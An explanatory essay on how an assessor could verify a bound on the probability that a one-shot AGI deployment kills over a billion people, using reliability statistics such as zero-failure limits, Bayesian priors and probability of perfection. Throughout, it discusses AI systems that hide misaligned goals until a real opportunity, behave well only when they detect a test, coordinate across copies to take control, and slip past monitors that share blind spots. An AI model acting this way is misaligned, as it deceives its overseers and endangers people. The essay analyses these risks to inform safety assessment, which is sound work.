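# Verifying a Bound on the Probability of Catastrophe Before a One-Shot AGI Deployment

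## The claim to be verified and why there is only one try

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as people across most intellectual work. Some researchers believe that a powerful enough AGI pursuing goals its builders did not intend could kill much or all of humanity. Anyone about to deploy one would want an upper bound on the probability of that outcome, and good reasons to trust the bound. Engineers set such bounds for aircraft and reactors, relying heavily on tests and the record of past failures. With an AGI this powerful, there may be no chance to learn from a first failure and try again.

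In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that he would settle for a powerful AGI able to perform one "pivotal superhuman engineering task" if using it carried a "less than fifty percent chan[c]e of killing more than one billion people". He added that someone who got that far could probably reach "under a 5% chance with only slightly more effort". He wanted "justifiable cause to believe" that the system would not kill everyone. He did not require proof, certainty or any particular method.

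By engineering standards this is a very loose bound. No regulator would certify an airliner on the finding that fewer than half of its flights end in a crash. It is loose even beside other threats to human survival. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected estimates of the odds of human extinction from asteroids, supernovae, biological weapons and similar causes, and the highest of them was 0.056%, roughly nine hundred times smaller than 50%. (The comparison is crude, because those estimates concern extinction and do not all cover the same period.)

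If people could repeat the deployment and survive every run, checking the 50% bound would be easy. A system that causes a catastrophe half the time would complete five independent deployments without one only about 3% of the time, so five clean runs would be strong evidence. But the trials would have to be both survivable and representative, with conditions drawn from the same distribution as those of real use. For a system able to kill a billion people, testing under real conditions means deploying it. This accounts for most of the difficulty of verifying Yudkowsky's bound, and the 50% figure adds very little.

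### AGI, misalignment and the pivotal task

People use "AGI" loosely. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky's book with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares notes that the two avoid the term because people disagree so much about its meaning, and that they worry about hypothetical systems that reason and plan far better than any human. The relevant threshold for verification is whether a system is powerful enough to cause or prevent a global catastrophe. A machine that only matches a competent office worker might fall short, although MIRI argues in *The Problem* that systems with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to systems that far surpass people in science, economics and war.

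A system is misaligned when its goals differ from the ones its builders intended. In the introduction to its version of Yudkowsky's list, MIRI traces the danger to three claims. The first, orthogonality, is that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so greater ability does not by itself bring goodwill. The second is that there are deep technical obstacles to giving a smarter-than-human system the right goals. The third, instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to gather resources, improve themselves and keep others from interfering. A system that did not hate people could still kill them because they were in the way, and it would have a reason to hide its real goals until it was nearly sure to win. An assessor has to worry most about this concealment, because it affects how much evidence good behaviour in a test provides.

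All of these claims have critics, but the task of verification does not depend on accepting them. Someone who thinks misalignment is unlikely still has to explain why the probability of catastrophe is below 50% for the particular machine about to start.

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, reserves the term "pivotal" for events that settle the outcome in humanity's favour or make a good outcome much more likely. The entry opens with a stricter test, quoted in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, that the event must make a large positive difference a billion years later. In *AGI Ruin*, the pivotal task has the narrower purpose of stopping everyone else from later building an AGI that kills people. Yudkowsky's stock example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI models. He does not recommend this, but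 offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real task would take.

Without this condition the bound would be trivial. A sponge, as Yudkowsky remarks, is very safe, but it does nothing to stop a rival laboratory from building something lethal six months later. Soares likewise argues in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* (2022) that AI systems which will not destroy the world already exist, and that the hard part is building one that is both safe and relevant. Yudkowsky goes further and holds that no task is both weak enough to be harmless and strong enough to be pivotal. This is a strong claim, and his main support for it is that people have looked for such a task without finding one. If he is right, the assessor cannot use the easiest argument for safety, that the system could not do the damage even if it tried, and must instead show that a system able to cause the catastrophe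 will not do so.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky uses "first critical try" to mean the first time anyone operates an AI at a level of intelligence where a misaligned system would kill everybody. His examples include a system that people have authorised to build molecular machinery, one that can reach the internet without permission and pay someone to assemble the ingredients, and one that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. *AGI Ruin* grants that before this point developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, because people survive those systems' errors and can study them. After it, developers can no longer learn from a sufficiently bad error. Yudkowsky thinks that with unlimited retries humanity would find out within a century which ideas work, and he attributes most of the danger to the lack of retries.

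The argument depends on a further step, which Yudkowsky set out at more length in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Whatever theory convinces the builders that the dangerous system is safe, they must have formed it from experiments on systems too weak to kill everyone. A weak system that reasons correctly will conclude that it cannot win, so even if it is disloyal, it has reason to behave as a loyal one would. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower need not become any cleverer between the two loans, because people can judge for themselves when stealing is worthwhile. A better laboratory would not solve this problem. The test is safe because the system lacks a real opportunity to win, but the assessor wants to know how it will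 behave when it has one.

The essay cites spaceflight cases in which much better understood machines failed at the first real attempt. NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best available reconstruction is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics precisely, had experience from earlier probes, and could test parts in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but none of this reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares, likewise observes that engineers only approximate the conditions of a Mars landing until the craft meets the Martian atmosphere.

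A second case concerns repair. The Viking 1 lander could receive new software by radio, so controllers could correct mistakes that its designers had not foreseen. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Giving an AGI an off-switch or a channel for corrections similarly improves the odds, but if that mechanism is faulty, there is again only one try. The AGI itself might also work against the mechanism.

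These stories show that good theory and careful tests can fail together, but not how often they do. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives reasons not to read too much into having only one try. Any action is a critical try with respect to some assumption. A person who sips from a new bottle of water could not learn from the mistake if it contained a deadly poison, but the risk is acceptable because the water is very unlikely to be poisoned. A small experiment near a supervolcano might be a critical try for the whole species and still be reasonable. Having one try is alarming only when failure is fairly likely. People also get some complicated things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by working up to them in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough.

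The dispute is over how close the resemblance is. Paul Christiano and Sam Marks, both alignment researchers, expect trial and error on weaker systems to teach a great deal. Yudkowsky does not deny that it teaches something. In the discussion beneath *Irretrievability*, several commenters agree that people will learn something before the critical try and that the question is whether they will learn enough. One of them reasonably adds that the essay's analogies cannot establish how much of that learning will transfer. The argument for a first critical try does not by itself give a probability of catastrophe, but it does imply that the most direct kind of evidence about that probability is unavailable.

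Carlsmith points out that people may not know when the first critical try is under way, since the threshold depends on what a system could do if it tried, and developers may misjudge that. There may also be more than one critical try. If each of five successive deployments carried an independent 50% chance of catastrophe, humanity would avoid catastrophe in all five about 3% of the time; at 5% each, it would do so about 77% of the time. In Yudkowsky's scheme, a successful pivotal task is supposed to end the series. A 50% bound is therefore much worse for a deployment that leaves the race running than for one that stops it.

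### What the claim has to fix

"Less than fifty percent" has no definite meaning until the assessor says what it is a percentage of. The 2022 passage specifies this only in part.

A bound on the probability of catastrophe must first define the catastrophe. Within a few lines, Yudkowsky speaks of killing more than a billion people, of killing literally everyone, and of there being any survivors at all. With over eight billion people alive, a deployment that killed two billion would break the first limit but count as a success under his remark that any survivors mean the problem is solved. Soares keeps the billion in his restatement, and it is the better choice for verification because it is definite and stricter. It still doesn't cover the lasting disempowerment of humanity, which many people fear and which Carlsmith counts alongside humanity's death. An AI could in principle take control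 of the world without killing a billion people, so anyone who cares about that outcome needs a second limit.

The claim must also specify the system, which is more than a file of trained parameters. The hazard a model poses depends on whether it has tools, network access, money, or the authority to run machinery, and on how many copies run at once and whether they can communicate. The claim has to cover what the system could get as well as what its operators gave it, because two of Yudkowsky's examples of a critical try depend on access that the system obtains without authorisation.

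"The system" may also be more than one agent. Carlsmith distinguishes three cases: a single AI could take over unaided, several AIs could take over by coordinating, or many AIs, each seeking power for its own reasons, together leave humans with none. An argument that no single copy could succeed alone covers only the first case.

The claim must also specify the exposure, meaning whether the probability is counted over one action, one year of operation, or the whole deployment. Soares explicitly ties the number to deploying the system, which is also the natural reading of the original. A bound of 50% per year would allow a near-certain catastrophe over ten years.

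A deployment also needs an end date, or at least a rule for when to stop counting deaths, since they may occur years after the act that caused them. The system may have built successors, and a claim that covers only the original would omit most of the danger. The count must include only deaths that the system causes, because around sixty million people die every year from all causes, or more than a billion over two decades.

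People could also use the system to kill. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, that report treats misuse separately from malfunctions, which include loss of control. The separation makes sense for research because the remedies differ. Making a system perfectly obedient, for example, doesn't protect anyone from an operator who orders a massacre. Yudkowsky's argument is about misalignment, but his wording covers any case in which the AGI kills a billion people, including one where somebody told it to. An assessor can defensibly leave misuse out if the claim says so and someone else bounds that risk, but leaving it out without saying so makes the deployment look safer than it is.

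With these points settled, the claim might read: "A named model with a stated set of tools will run in at most a thousand copies on a stated pivotal task that lasts two years. The probability is below 50% that this deployment, including any successor the system builds and any access it gains, will cause more than one billion deaths within twenty years of its start, not counting deaths its operators intended." This wording is clumsier than the original, but evidence can now count for or against the claim.

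### A frequency or a degree of belief

The word "probability" has two common meanings, and the bound means something different under each. A probability can be a frequency, which is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of similar trials. For example, an engine type might fail once in a hundred thousand flights, a rate that can be estimated more accurately by observing more flights. A probability can also be a degree of belief, which states how strongly the evidence supports a claim. When a doctor says there is a 30% chance that a patient has a certain disease, the patient either has it or does not, and the 30% describes how strongly the test results so far support the diagnosis.

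A finished AGI on the eve of deployment is mostly in the patient's position. Training is over and the parameters no longer change. Whatever dispositions the system has, it has already, including the way it would act on finding a real opportunity to seize control. Carlsmith allows for this when he writes that the default path might be "objectively safe, even if subjectively risky". Some true chance remains, in the random element of how a model picks its outputs and in what the world happens to put in front of it. A small formula keeps the two parts apart. Let $M$ stand for the system having a disposition that tends to produce a catastrophe in this deployment, and $C$ for the catastrophe. Then

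$$P(C) = P(C \mid M)\,P(M) + P(C \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a system with such a disposition would cause a catastrophe 90% of the time, that a system without it would cause one by accident 1% of the time, and that the assessor gives $M$ a probability of 40%. The total probability of catastrophe is then $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.01 \times 0.6$, or about 37%. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, where $P(M)$ reflects the assessor's uncertainty about whether the system has the disposition, a fact that is already settled.

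Two honest assessors with different evidence can estimate the probability of catastrophe at 20% and 70% for the same machine. An estimate can also change sharply overnight, with no change to the machine, because someone found a flaw in a test. The most important word in Yudkowsky's demand is "justifiable". The belief has to follow from reasons that another person can inspect, so a developer's sincere feeling that the risk is 10% is not enough.

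The probability can still be treated as a frequency if the assessor imagines all the systems that developers might build in this way and that would pass the same tests, and asks what share of them would cause a catastrophe. This is useful because it makes the assessor consider how often evidence of this quality misleads. But nobody can count an imaginary population, so the share is itself a matter of judgement.

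A bound also differs from the assessor's confidence in it. If an assessor is 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, the remaining 5% can matter more than the rate. For example, an assessor might be 90% sure of a theory that puts the risk from deployment at 1%, and think the risk is 90% if the theory is wrong. The overall probability of catastrophe is then $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9$, or just under 10%, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the chance that the theory is wrong.

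The distinction between frequency and belief also helps with Yudkowsky's remark that 5% would take only slightly more effort than 50%. Soares defends the remark with an analogy from computing. If a randomised circuit gives the right answer 51% of the time, it is usually not hard to do much better. Taking the majority answer from about 6,800 independent runs, for example, reduces the error to 5%. The analogy fails for deployment because nobody can take the majority verdict of several thousand deployments. Soares also gives a better reason, which is that a team that can get an AGI of pivotal strength below a 50% chance of catastrophe has probably solved most of the alignment problem, and the rest should be easy.

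That may be right about building the system, but it is much less clearly right about verifying it. The 50% might arise because two theories of the machine are equally well supported, one predicting that it is safe and the other that it is lethal. In that case, a small adjustment to the machine may not help. To lower the probability of catastrophe from 50% to 5%, the assessor needs evidence that is nineteen times as likely to appear if the system is safe as if it is not. A test that a deceptive system would pass as easily as a safe one provides no such evidence.

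### From one deployment to one action

Developers test actions, or short runs of them, while the bound concerns a whole deployment, so an assessor needs a way to convert between the two. Call an action consequential if it could, in the wrong circumstances, start a catastrophe. Let the deployment include $N$ such actions, each with the same small probability $p$ of causing one, and assume for now that they are independent. The deployment escapes only if every action does, which gives

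$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln(1-P)}{N}$$

when $N$ is large. A thousand copies of a model, each taking one consequential action a minute, reach a billion actions in a little under two years. For $N = 10^9$ a total of 50% allows $0.693 / 10^9$, or about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ per action. A total of 5% allows about $5 \times 10^{-11}$.

| Independent consequential actions | Allowed per action for a 50% total | Allowed per action for a 5% total |
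|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 million | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 billion | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The bound that seemed far too generous for a whole deployment requires that each action have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. The two figures describe the same risk over different exposures. A developer's report that a model misbehaved in only one of a million test actions is therefore not reassuring unless we also know how many actions the deployment will contain and how bad the misbehaviour was.

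Part of this calculation holds without assuming independence. The probability that at least one of $N$ events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, however the events are related. Keeping each action's probability of catastrophe below $5 \times 10^{-10}$ therefore guarantees a total probability of at most 50% over a billion actions. But if the actions are not independent, a deployment can meet the bound even when some single action is far riskier than the table allows, and a long run of harmless actions can be much weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

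For an AGI, the assumption fails in the case that matters most. All thousand copies run on the same parameters, so if one of them has a disposition to seize control when a real chance comes, the others have it too. Carlsmith describes other ways that separate AI agents could make the same choice without any agreement. A war or natural disaster could make seizing power more promising for all of them at once, or one agent could move first and the rest could see a reason to join in.

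In the extreme case, the system has a 40% chance of hiding such a disposition, would certainly act on it at the first real opportunity, and is otherwise harmless. If an opportunity comes, the probability of catastrophe is 40% whether the deployment contains a thousand actions or a billion. A real deployment would carry both kinds of risk, and the assessor can divide the allowed risk between them. If the limit is 50% and 40% is set aside for the hidden disposition, ordinary slips over a billion actions may add at most another 10%, or $10^{-10}$ per action.

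The same dependence undermines the evidence from testing. A million harmless actions would be good evidence about the next million if each action were an independent draw. But if one disposition governs them all, and none of the million offered a real opportunity, a deceptive system and a loyal one would have produced the same clean record, so the tests would leave the 40% unchanged.

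## What tests without a failure can prove

Developers who offer a clean test record as evidence of safety are making a statistical argument. If the tests are independent and representative, statisticians can calculate exactly how strong that argument is. The result is a best case because it assumes the system doesn't hide what it would do.

### The zero-failure limit

Suppose each test ends in failure with the same unknown probability $q$. Then $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-q)^n$. A clean record is unlikely when $q$ is large, so it counts as evidence against large values of $q$. By convention, statisticians reject every value of $q$ that would have given the record less than a 5% chance of occurring. Solving $(1-q)^n = 0.05$ gives the highest value that remains, known as the 95% upper limit:

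$$q_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$, rounded up, and the approximation is good for $n$ above about 30. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the result in 1983.

| Upper limit on the probability of failure | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
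| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

The first row shows that supporting Yudkowsky's 50% bound would take five clean runs, each a full deployment that could itself cause the catastrophe. The 5% bound is even less practical to test this way, because 59 deployments of a system with a risk of exactly 5% per deployment would cause a catastrophe with 95% probability. A single clean deployment excludes only values of $q$ above 95%.

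Counting actions instead of deployments does not reduce the evidence needed. If a deployment consists of a billion independent actions, a 50% limit on the probability of catastrophe allows about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ per action. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence takes about 4.3 billion actions without a catastrophe, which is equivalent to 4.3 deployments and rounds up to the same five. Developers can test actions in a simulation where nobody dies, but then they have to show that the simulated actions are representative.

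Kaur applies the arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts, is large enough to support a 1% limit on common harms, which requires 299 prompts without a failure. For rare harms, a clean result provides almost no evidence. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model produces harm on one prompt in 1,000 or on one in 2,000. A clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower, so it only barely favours the lower rate. For rates of one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, the ratio is about 0.997.

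A test that separates safe from unsafe models well can provide as much evidence as thousands of passive prompts. Kaur considers a hypothetical red-team campaign that would draw harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A clean campaign is then nine times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, and matching it would take about 4,400 passive prompts at a harm rate of one in a thousand. Two independent clean campaigns would give a ratio of 81, well above the 19 needed to lower an assessor's probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 5%. But if the campaign also drew harmful behaviour from 90% of safe models, a clean result would provide no evidence either way. The number of tests therefore matters less than how differently safe and unsafe systems would behave in them, and nobody has measured that difference for a system that might be hiding its goals.

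### Starting from a belief about the failure rate

The 95% in the zero-failure limit means that, whatever the true value of $q$, this method sets the limit too low at most 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that $q$ lies below the limit. An assessor deciding about one machine wants the probability that this machine will fail. To get that from test results, the assessor must also state how likely they thought different values of $q$ were before the tests.

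Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked this out for programs that run continuously. They assume that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$, so that it survives a time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. To represent an observer with no relevant knowledge, they treat every value of $\lambda$ as equally likely at the start. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives $\lambda$ the density $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Averaging the chance of survival over that density gives

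$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t + t_0}.$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the answer is one half. An observer who starts out ignorant and has seen a system work for a thousand hours should give even odds that it will work for another thousand. To conclude that the median time to failure is $10^9$ hours, the observer would need to see $10^9$ hours of operation without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

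For a two-year AGI deployment, the formula requires two clean years of representative operation to bring the probability of catastrophe down to 50%, and 38 clean years to bring it down to 5%. The zero-failure limit is stricter because it also requires 95% confidence, which raises those figures to about 8.6 and 117 years. Littlewood and Strigini note that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer has very strong prior beliefs. Even on the more lenient calculation, developers would need a clean record at least as long as the deployment itself before they could justify starting it.

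Real assessors are not ignorant, of course. They know how a system was built, and they may have good reasons to trust it. Littlewood and Strigini represent such knowledge with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$, and a density proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$. Roughly speaking, an observer with this prior is in the position of someone who has already watched the system for $b$ hours and counted $a$ failures. New evidence simply adds to the two totals, so that after $t_0$ further hours without a failure

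$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}.$$

The ignorant observer is the case $a = 1$, $b = 0$.

Suppose the requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours and the developers can test for only a thousand. An observer whose prior has $a = 0.11$ and $b = 837.2$ would accept the system after a thousand hours without a failure. But before the test, that observer already gives the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test raises this to 50%. With another suitable prior, which has $a = 0.5$, the chance starts at 49.9%. In both cases, the observer has nearly all of the final confidence before the test begins.

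If a developer claims a low probability of catastrophe after a short test with no failures, the claim depends almost entirely on the reasons for the prior, so a reviewer should examine those reasons. The claim may still be correct, since the prior may rest on excellent engineering evidence.

### Testing time and redundant versions

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached similar conclusions about flight-control software in the same year. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they consider a program whose probability of failure over a ten-hour flight must be no more than $10^{-9}$. A program that just meets this requirement fails about once in $10^{10}$ hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

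Finding and fixing faults does not get round the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the rest take longer and longer to appear. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as the testers removed its first few bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight standard, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

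AI developers can test faster than this because they can run many copies of a model at once, and they need less testing because the 50% bound is far looser than an aviation standard. A hundred thousand copies that each took one action a minute would produce the necessary 4.3 billion actions in about a month. Testing time is therefore no obstacle to verifying Yudkowsky's bound, provided that the actions are independent and representative. Of Butler and Finelli's arguments, the one about independence carries over best to AI.

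Engineers often build reliable hardware from unreliable parts by installing three and taking a majority vote. If each part fails once in a million uses and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in $10^{12}$ uses. Separate teams can apply the same method to software by writing three versions from one specification, but Butler and Finelli point out that the low failure rate comes entirely from the assumption of independence. For a program that runs once a second, the system failure probability is about $10^{-8}$ per hour under that assumption, but could be anything up to about $10^{-2}$ without it.

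John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. They rejected it at the 99% confidence level because the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder for every team. If 1% of inputs are hard, and every version fails on 10% of the hard ones and none of the rest, then each version fails on one input in a thousand. Even if the versions fail independently on the hard inputs, a given pair fails together on one input in ten thousand, rather than the one in a million that independence across all inputs would predict.

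Even long testing can miss this dependence. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in $10^5$ hours and coincident failures occur once in $10^7$ hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no coincident failures. Anyone who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate about three hundred times too low.

The same objection applies to multiplying together the error rates of several systems that monitor an AGI deployment. If developers trained the monitors on similar data, or built them from the same base model, the monitors probably tend to fail on the same cases. An AGI trying to evade them would also look for those cases. Several monitors may still reduce the risk a great deal, but the assessor needs evidence about how often they fail together, which is as hard to collect as evidence about the whole system.

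Another way to avoid testing a whole catastrophe is to divide it into steps. Evaluators start a model at each step of a dangerous task, such as acquiring its own computing resources, and check whether it can reach the next. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what a record of failures on these tests proves. In their example, the model fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. At 97.5% confidence, it could still have about a 9% chance of passing each step, and so a one-in-17,000 chance of passing all four in a row. If every failed attempt sends the model back to the beginning, the evaluators can conclude that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, they can conclude this for only 10 attempts.

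Both figures assume that the model's chance of passing a step in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened so far. The tests do not check this assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a simple case where an average misleads. Suppose a hidden factor, present in a fraction $r$ of campaigns, decides whether every attempt in the campaign succeeds. A fresh attempt at either of two steps succeeds with probability $r$, so multiplication gives $r^2$ for the pair, but the true probability is $r$. If $r$ is 10%, the calculated risk is 1% and the real risk is 10%. A disposition shared by every copy of an AGI would be a factor of this kind.

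### The probability of perfection

All of these calculations assume that failures occur at some rate, however low. But software does not wear out. If it contains no fault that can cause a particular failure in a given environment, it can run there forever without that failure. This suggests estimating the probability that the software has no such fault.

Let $p$ now stand for the probability that a system contains no fault that could ever cause the failure in its stated environment. This is its probability of perfection. Let $f$ be the probability of failure per use if there is such a fault. Then the probability of surviving $n$ independent uses is

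$$P(\text{survive } n \text{ uses}) = p + (1-p)(1-f)^n.$$

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, draw attention to the first term. As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays constant, so the first term is the minimum chance of survival, however long the deployment lasts. For example, if $p$ is 60% and $f$ is one in a million, the system survives a thousand uses with probability 99.96%, a million with probability 75%, and a billion with probability 60%.

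That makes the first term well suited to a one-time decision about an AGI. To meet the bound using failure rates, an assessor must show that each of a billion actions has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Defending a 50% probability of perfection meets the same bound without estimating any rate. It also does not require knowing how many consequential actions the deployment will contain or how often the system will find a real opportunity to seize control, neither of which anyone is likely to know in advance. The 5% bound requires a 95% probability of perfection.

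The approach also suits this kind of uncertainty, since $p$ is a degree of belief about a disposition that the finished model already has or lacks. "Perfection" allows any number of mistakes as long as none of them could cause the catastrophe, but it has to rule out catastrophes from accidents as well as from hidden goals.

The difficulty is justifying a value for $p$. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, say that developers might be able to make inherently simple products fault-free, and that evidence of this could come from proofs, stringent inspection or the history of similar products made by the same process. An AGI is among the least simple products people have tried to build. Its stated environment also includes much of the world, whereas a reactor's shutdown software handles a short list of inputs.

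Clean tests can substantially raise $p$, the probability of perfection, only if a faulty system would probably have failed at least one of them. If $p$ starts at 50% and the system passes a thousand tests, the result depends on $f$, the chance that a faulty system fails any one test. If $f$ is 1%, $p$ rises to 99.996%. If $f$ is one in a million, $p$ rises only to 50.02%. If the fault is a disposition that stays dormant until a real opportunity arises, and the tests offer none, $f$ is zero under test and $p$ does not change.

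Rushby and colleagues use the formula to explain how aviation authorities certify aircraft. A new type might complete about a thousand test flights, while its fleet might eventually make a hundred million or more. The authorities cannot justify a prediction over that whole lifetime, but they only need enough confidence for the first six months with a small fleet. Failure-free operation during that period then supports a prediction for a longer period with a larger fleet.

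Staged deployment of an AGI would follow the same pattern, and it would help against faults that appear at a steady rate. But unlike aircraft software, a misaligned AGI may well wait until it has more copies, money or access before causing harm. And although the authorities can ground the rest of a fleet after an early crash, an AGI that causes the catastrophe at an early stage leaves no chance to cancel the later ones.

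### The worst prior an assessor can defend

To combine a probability of perfection with a failure-free record, the assessor also needs a prior for $f$, the system's failure rate if it is faulty. Hardly anyone can defend a full distribution for $f$. Strigini and Povyakalo observe that experts judge probabilities well mainly where they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do, but that an expert in critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates.

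Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a full prior distribution. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "the probability of perfection is at least 50%". Many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the worst answer after the observed evidence. If that answer is acceptable, the assessor does not have to argue about the rest of the distribution.

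When the only stated belief is a probability of perfection $p$, the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate. After $r$ clean uses, the guaranteed chance of surviving $n$ more is

$$\min_{0 < f < 1}\; \frac{p + (1-p)(1-f)^{r+n}}{p + (1-p)(1-f)^{r}}.$$

The worst value of $f$ is somewhere in the middle, because a system with a very high failure rate would have failed already and one with a very low rate will probably survive the future uses too. If $p$ is 50% and the system faces as many future uses as it has already survived, its guaranteed chance of surviving them is about 83%. If $p$ is 90%, that chance is about 97%.

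The guarantee weakens as deployment grows longer relative to testing. If developers have a million clean test actions and plan a billion actions in deployment, then with $p$ at 50% the formula gives a guaranteed chance of survival of 50.2%, only 0.2 percentage points higher than without the tests. If the assessor will not defend any positive $p$, the guaranteed chance is zero however long the clean record is.

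Strigini and Povyakalo also warn that a cautious-looking assumption can have the opposite effect. An assessor who assumes that a faulty system would fail on nearly every use must conclude, after a few clean tests, that the system is almost certainly perfect. The argument that a misaligned model would have shown some sign of it by now also depends on assuming a high value of $f$ under test, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

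Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to more detailed beliefs and measure how much the unstated part of a prior can matter. They start from an assessor who treats all failure probabilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This assessor needs 4,602 failure-free uses to be 99% sure that the next 46 will be failure-free. They then keep only three facts about that prior: how much probability it puts below one in a million, between one in a million and one in ten thousand, and above one in ten thousand. Under the worst prior that agrees on those three figures, the assessor needs 46,861 failure-free uses. The original prior's shape within those three ranges, which nobody had argued for, had therefore replaced about nine-tenths of the evidence that a cautious assessor would demand.

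A conservative answer is conservative only for the claim it was worked out for, because the prior that gives the most pessimistic prediction of future survival may be generous about another claim, such as an upper limit on the failure rate. The method also assumes that uses are independent, and Salako and Muhammad report earlier findings that small departures from independence can change its results a great deal.

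In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Salako and Muhammad describe a self-driving car monitor that must raise an alarm in unsafe driving conditions. Before seeing any operational data, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's error rate is below about one in ten billion. With this strong prior, their formula requires about 750,000 error-free decisions to make the assessor 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a quarter of the three million that the zero-failure limit requires. If the monitor then makes a single error, the assessor's guaranteed confidence can fall to zero, and under some sets of beliefs no amount of later success restores it. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage, since a single failure refutes the claim that the system had no faults.

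For an AGI, the method is mostly useful for showing how much of a claimed bound comes from the tests and how much from beliefs the assessor held before them. It cannot supply missing evidence. When the claim is that a new kind of system will get through its only critical try, nearly all of the bound will usually come from those prior beliefs.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives a clean test record as evidence for a bound should ask:

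- What was one test, and how many were there? *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that AI developers have published. One counts repeated runs of a single task. Another counts tasks, and gives the model thirty attempts at each. Neither count can go straight into a formula for independent trials. A reported 0% with no total may not even mean zero failures, since the developer may have rounded it.
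- What counted as a failure, and would the scoring have caught it? Kaur notes that a harm rate belongs to a model and a scoring rule together. A stricter judge can find failures in a record that looked clean, and no test can count a kind of failure that nobody has thought to look for.
- Did the test conditions come from the same distribution as those of deployment, and could the system tell the difference? A system that behaves well only when it detects a test can produce a clean record of any length.
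- How likely was an unsafe system to pass? Without an estimate of this, the reviewer cannot say whether the record favours safety at all. The best support would come from running the same tests on models that are known to be unsafe.
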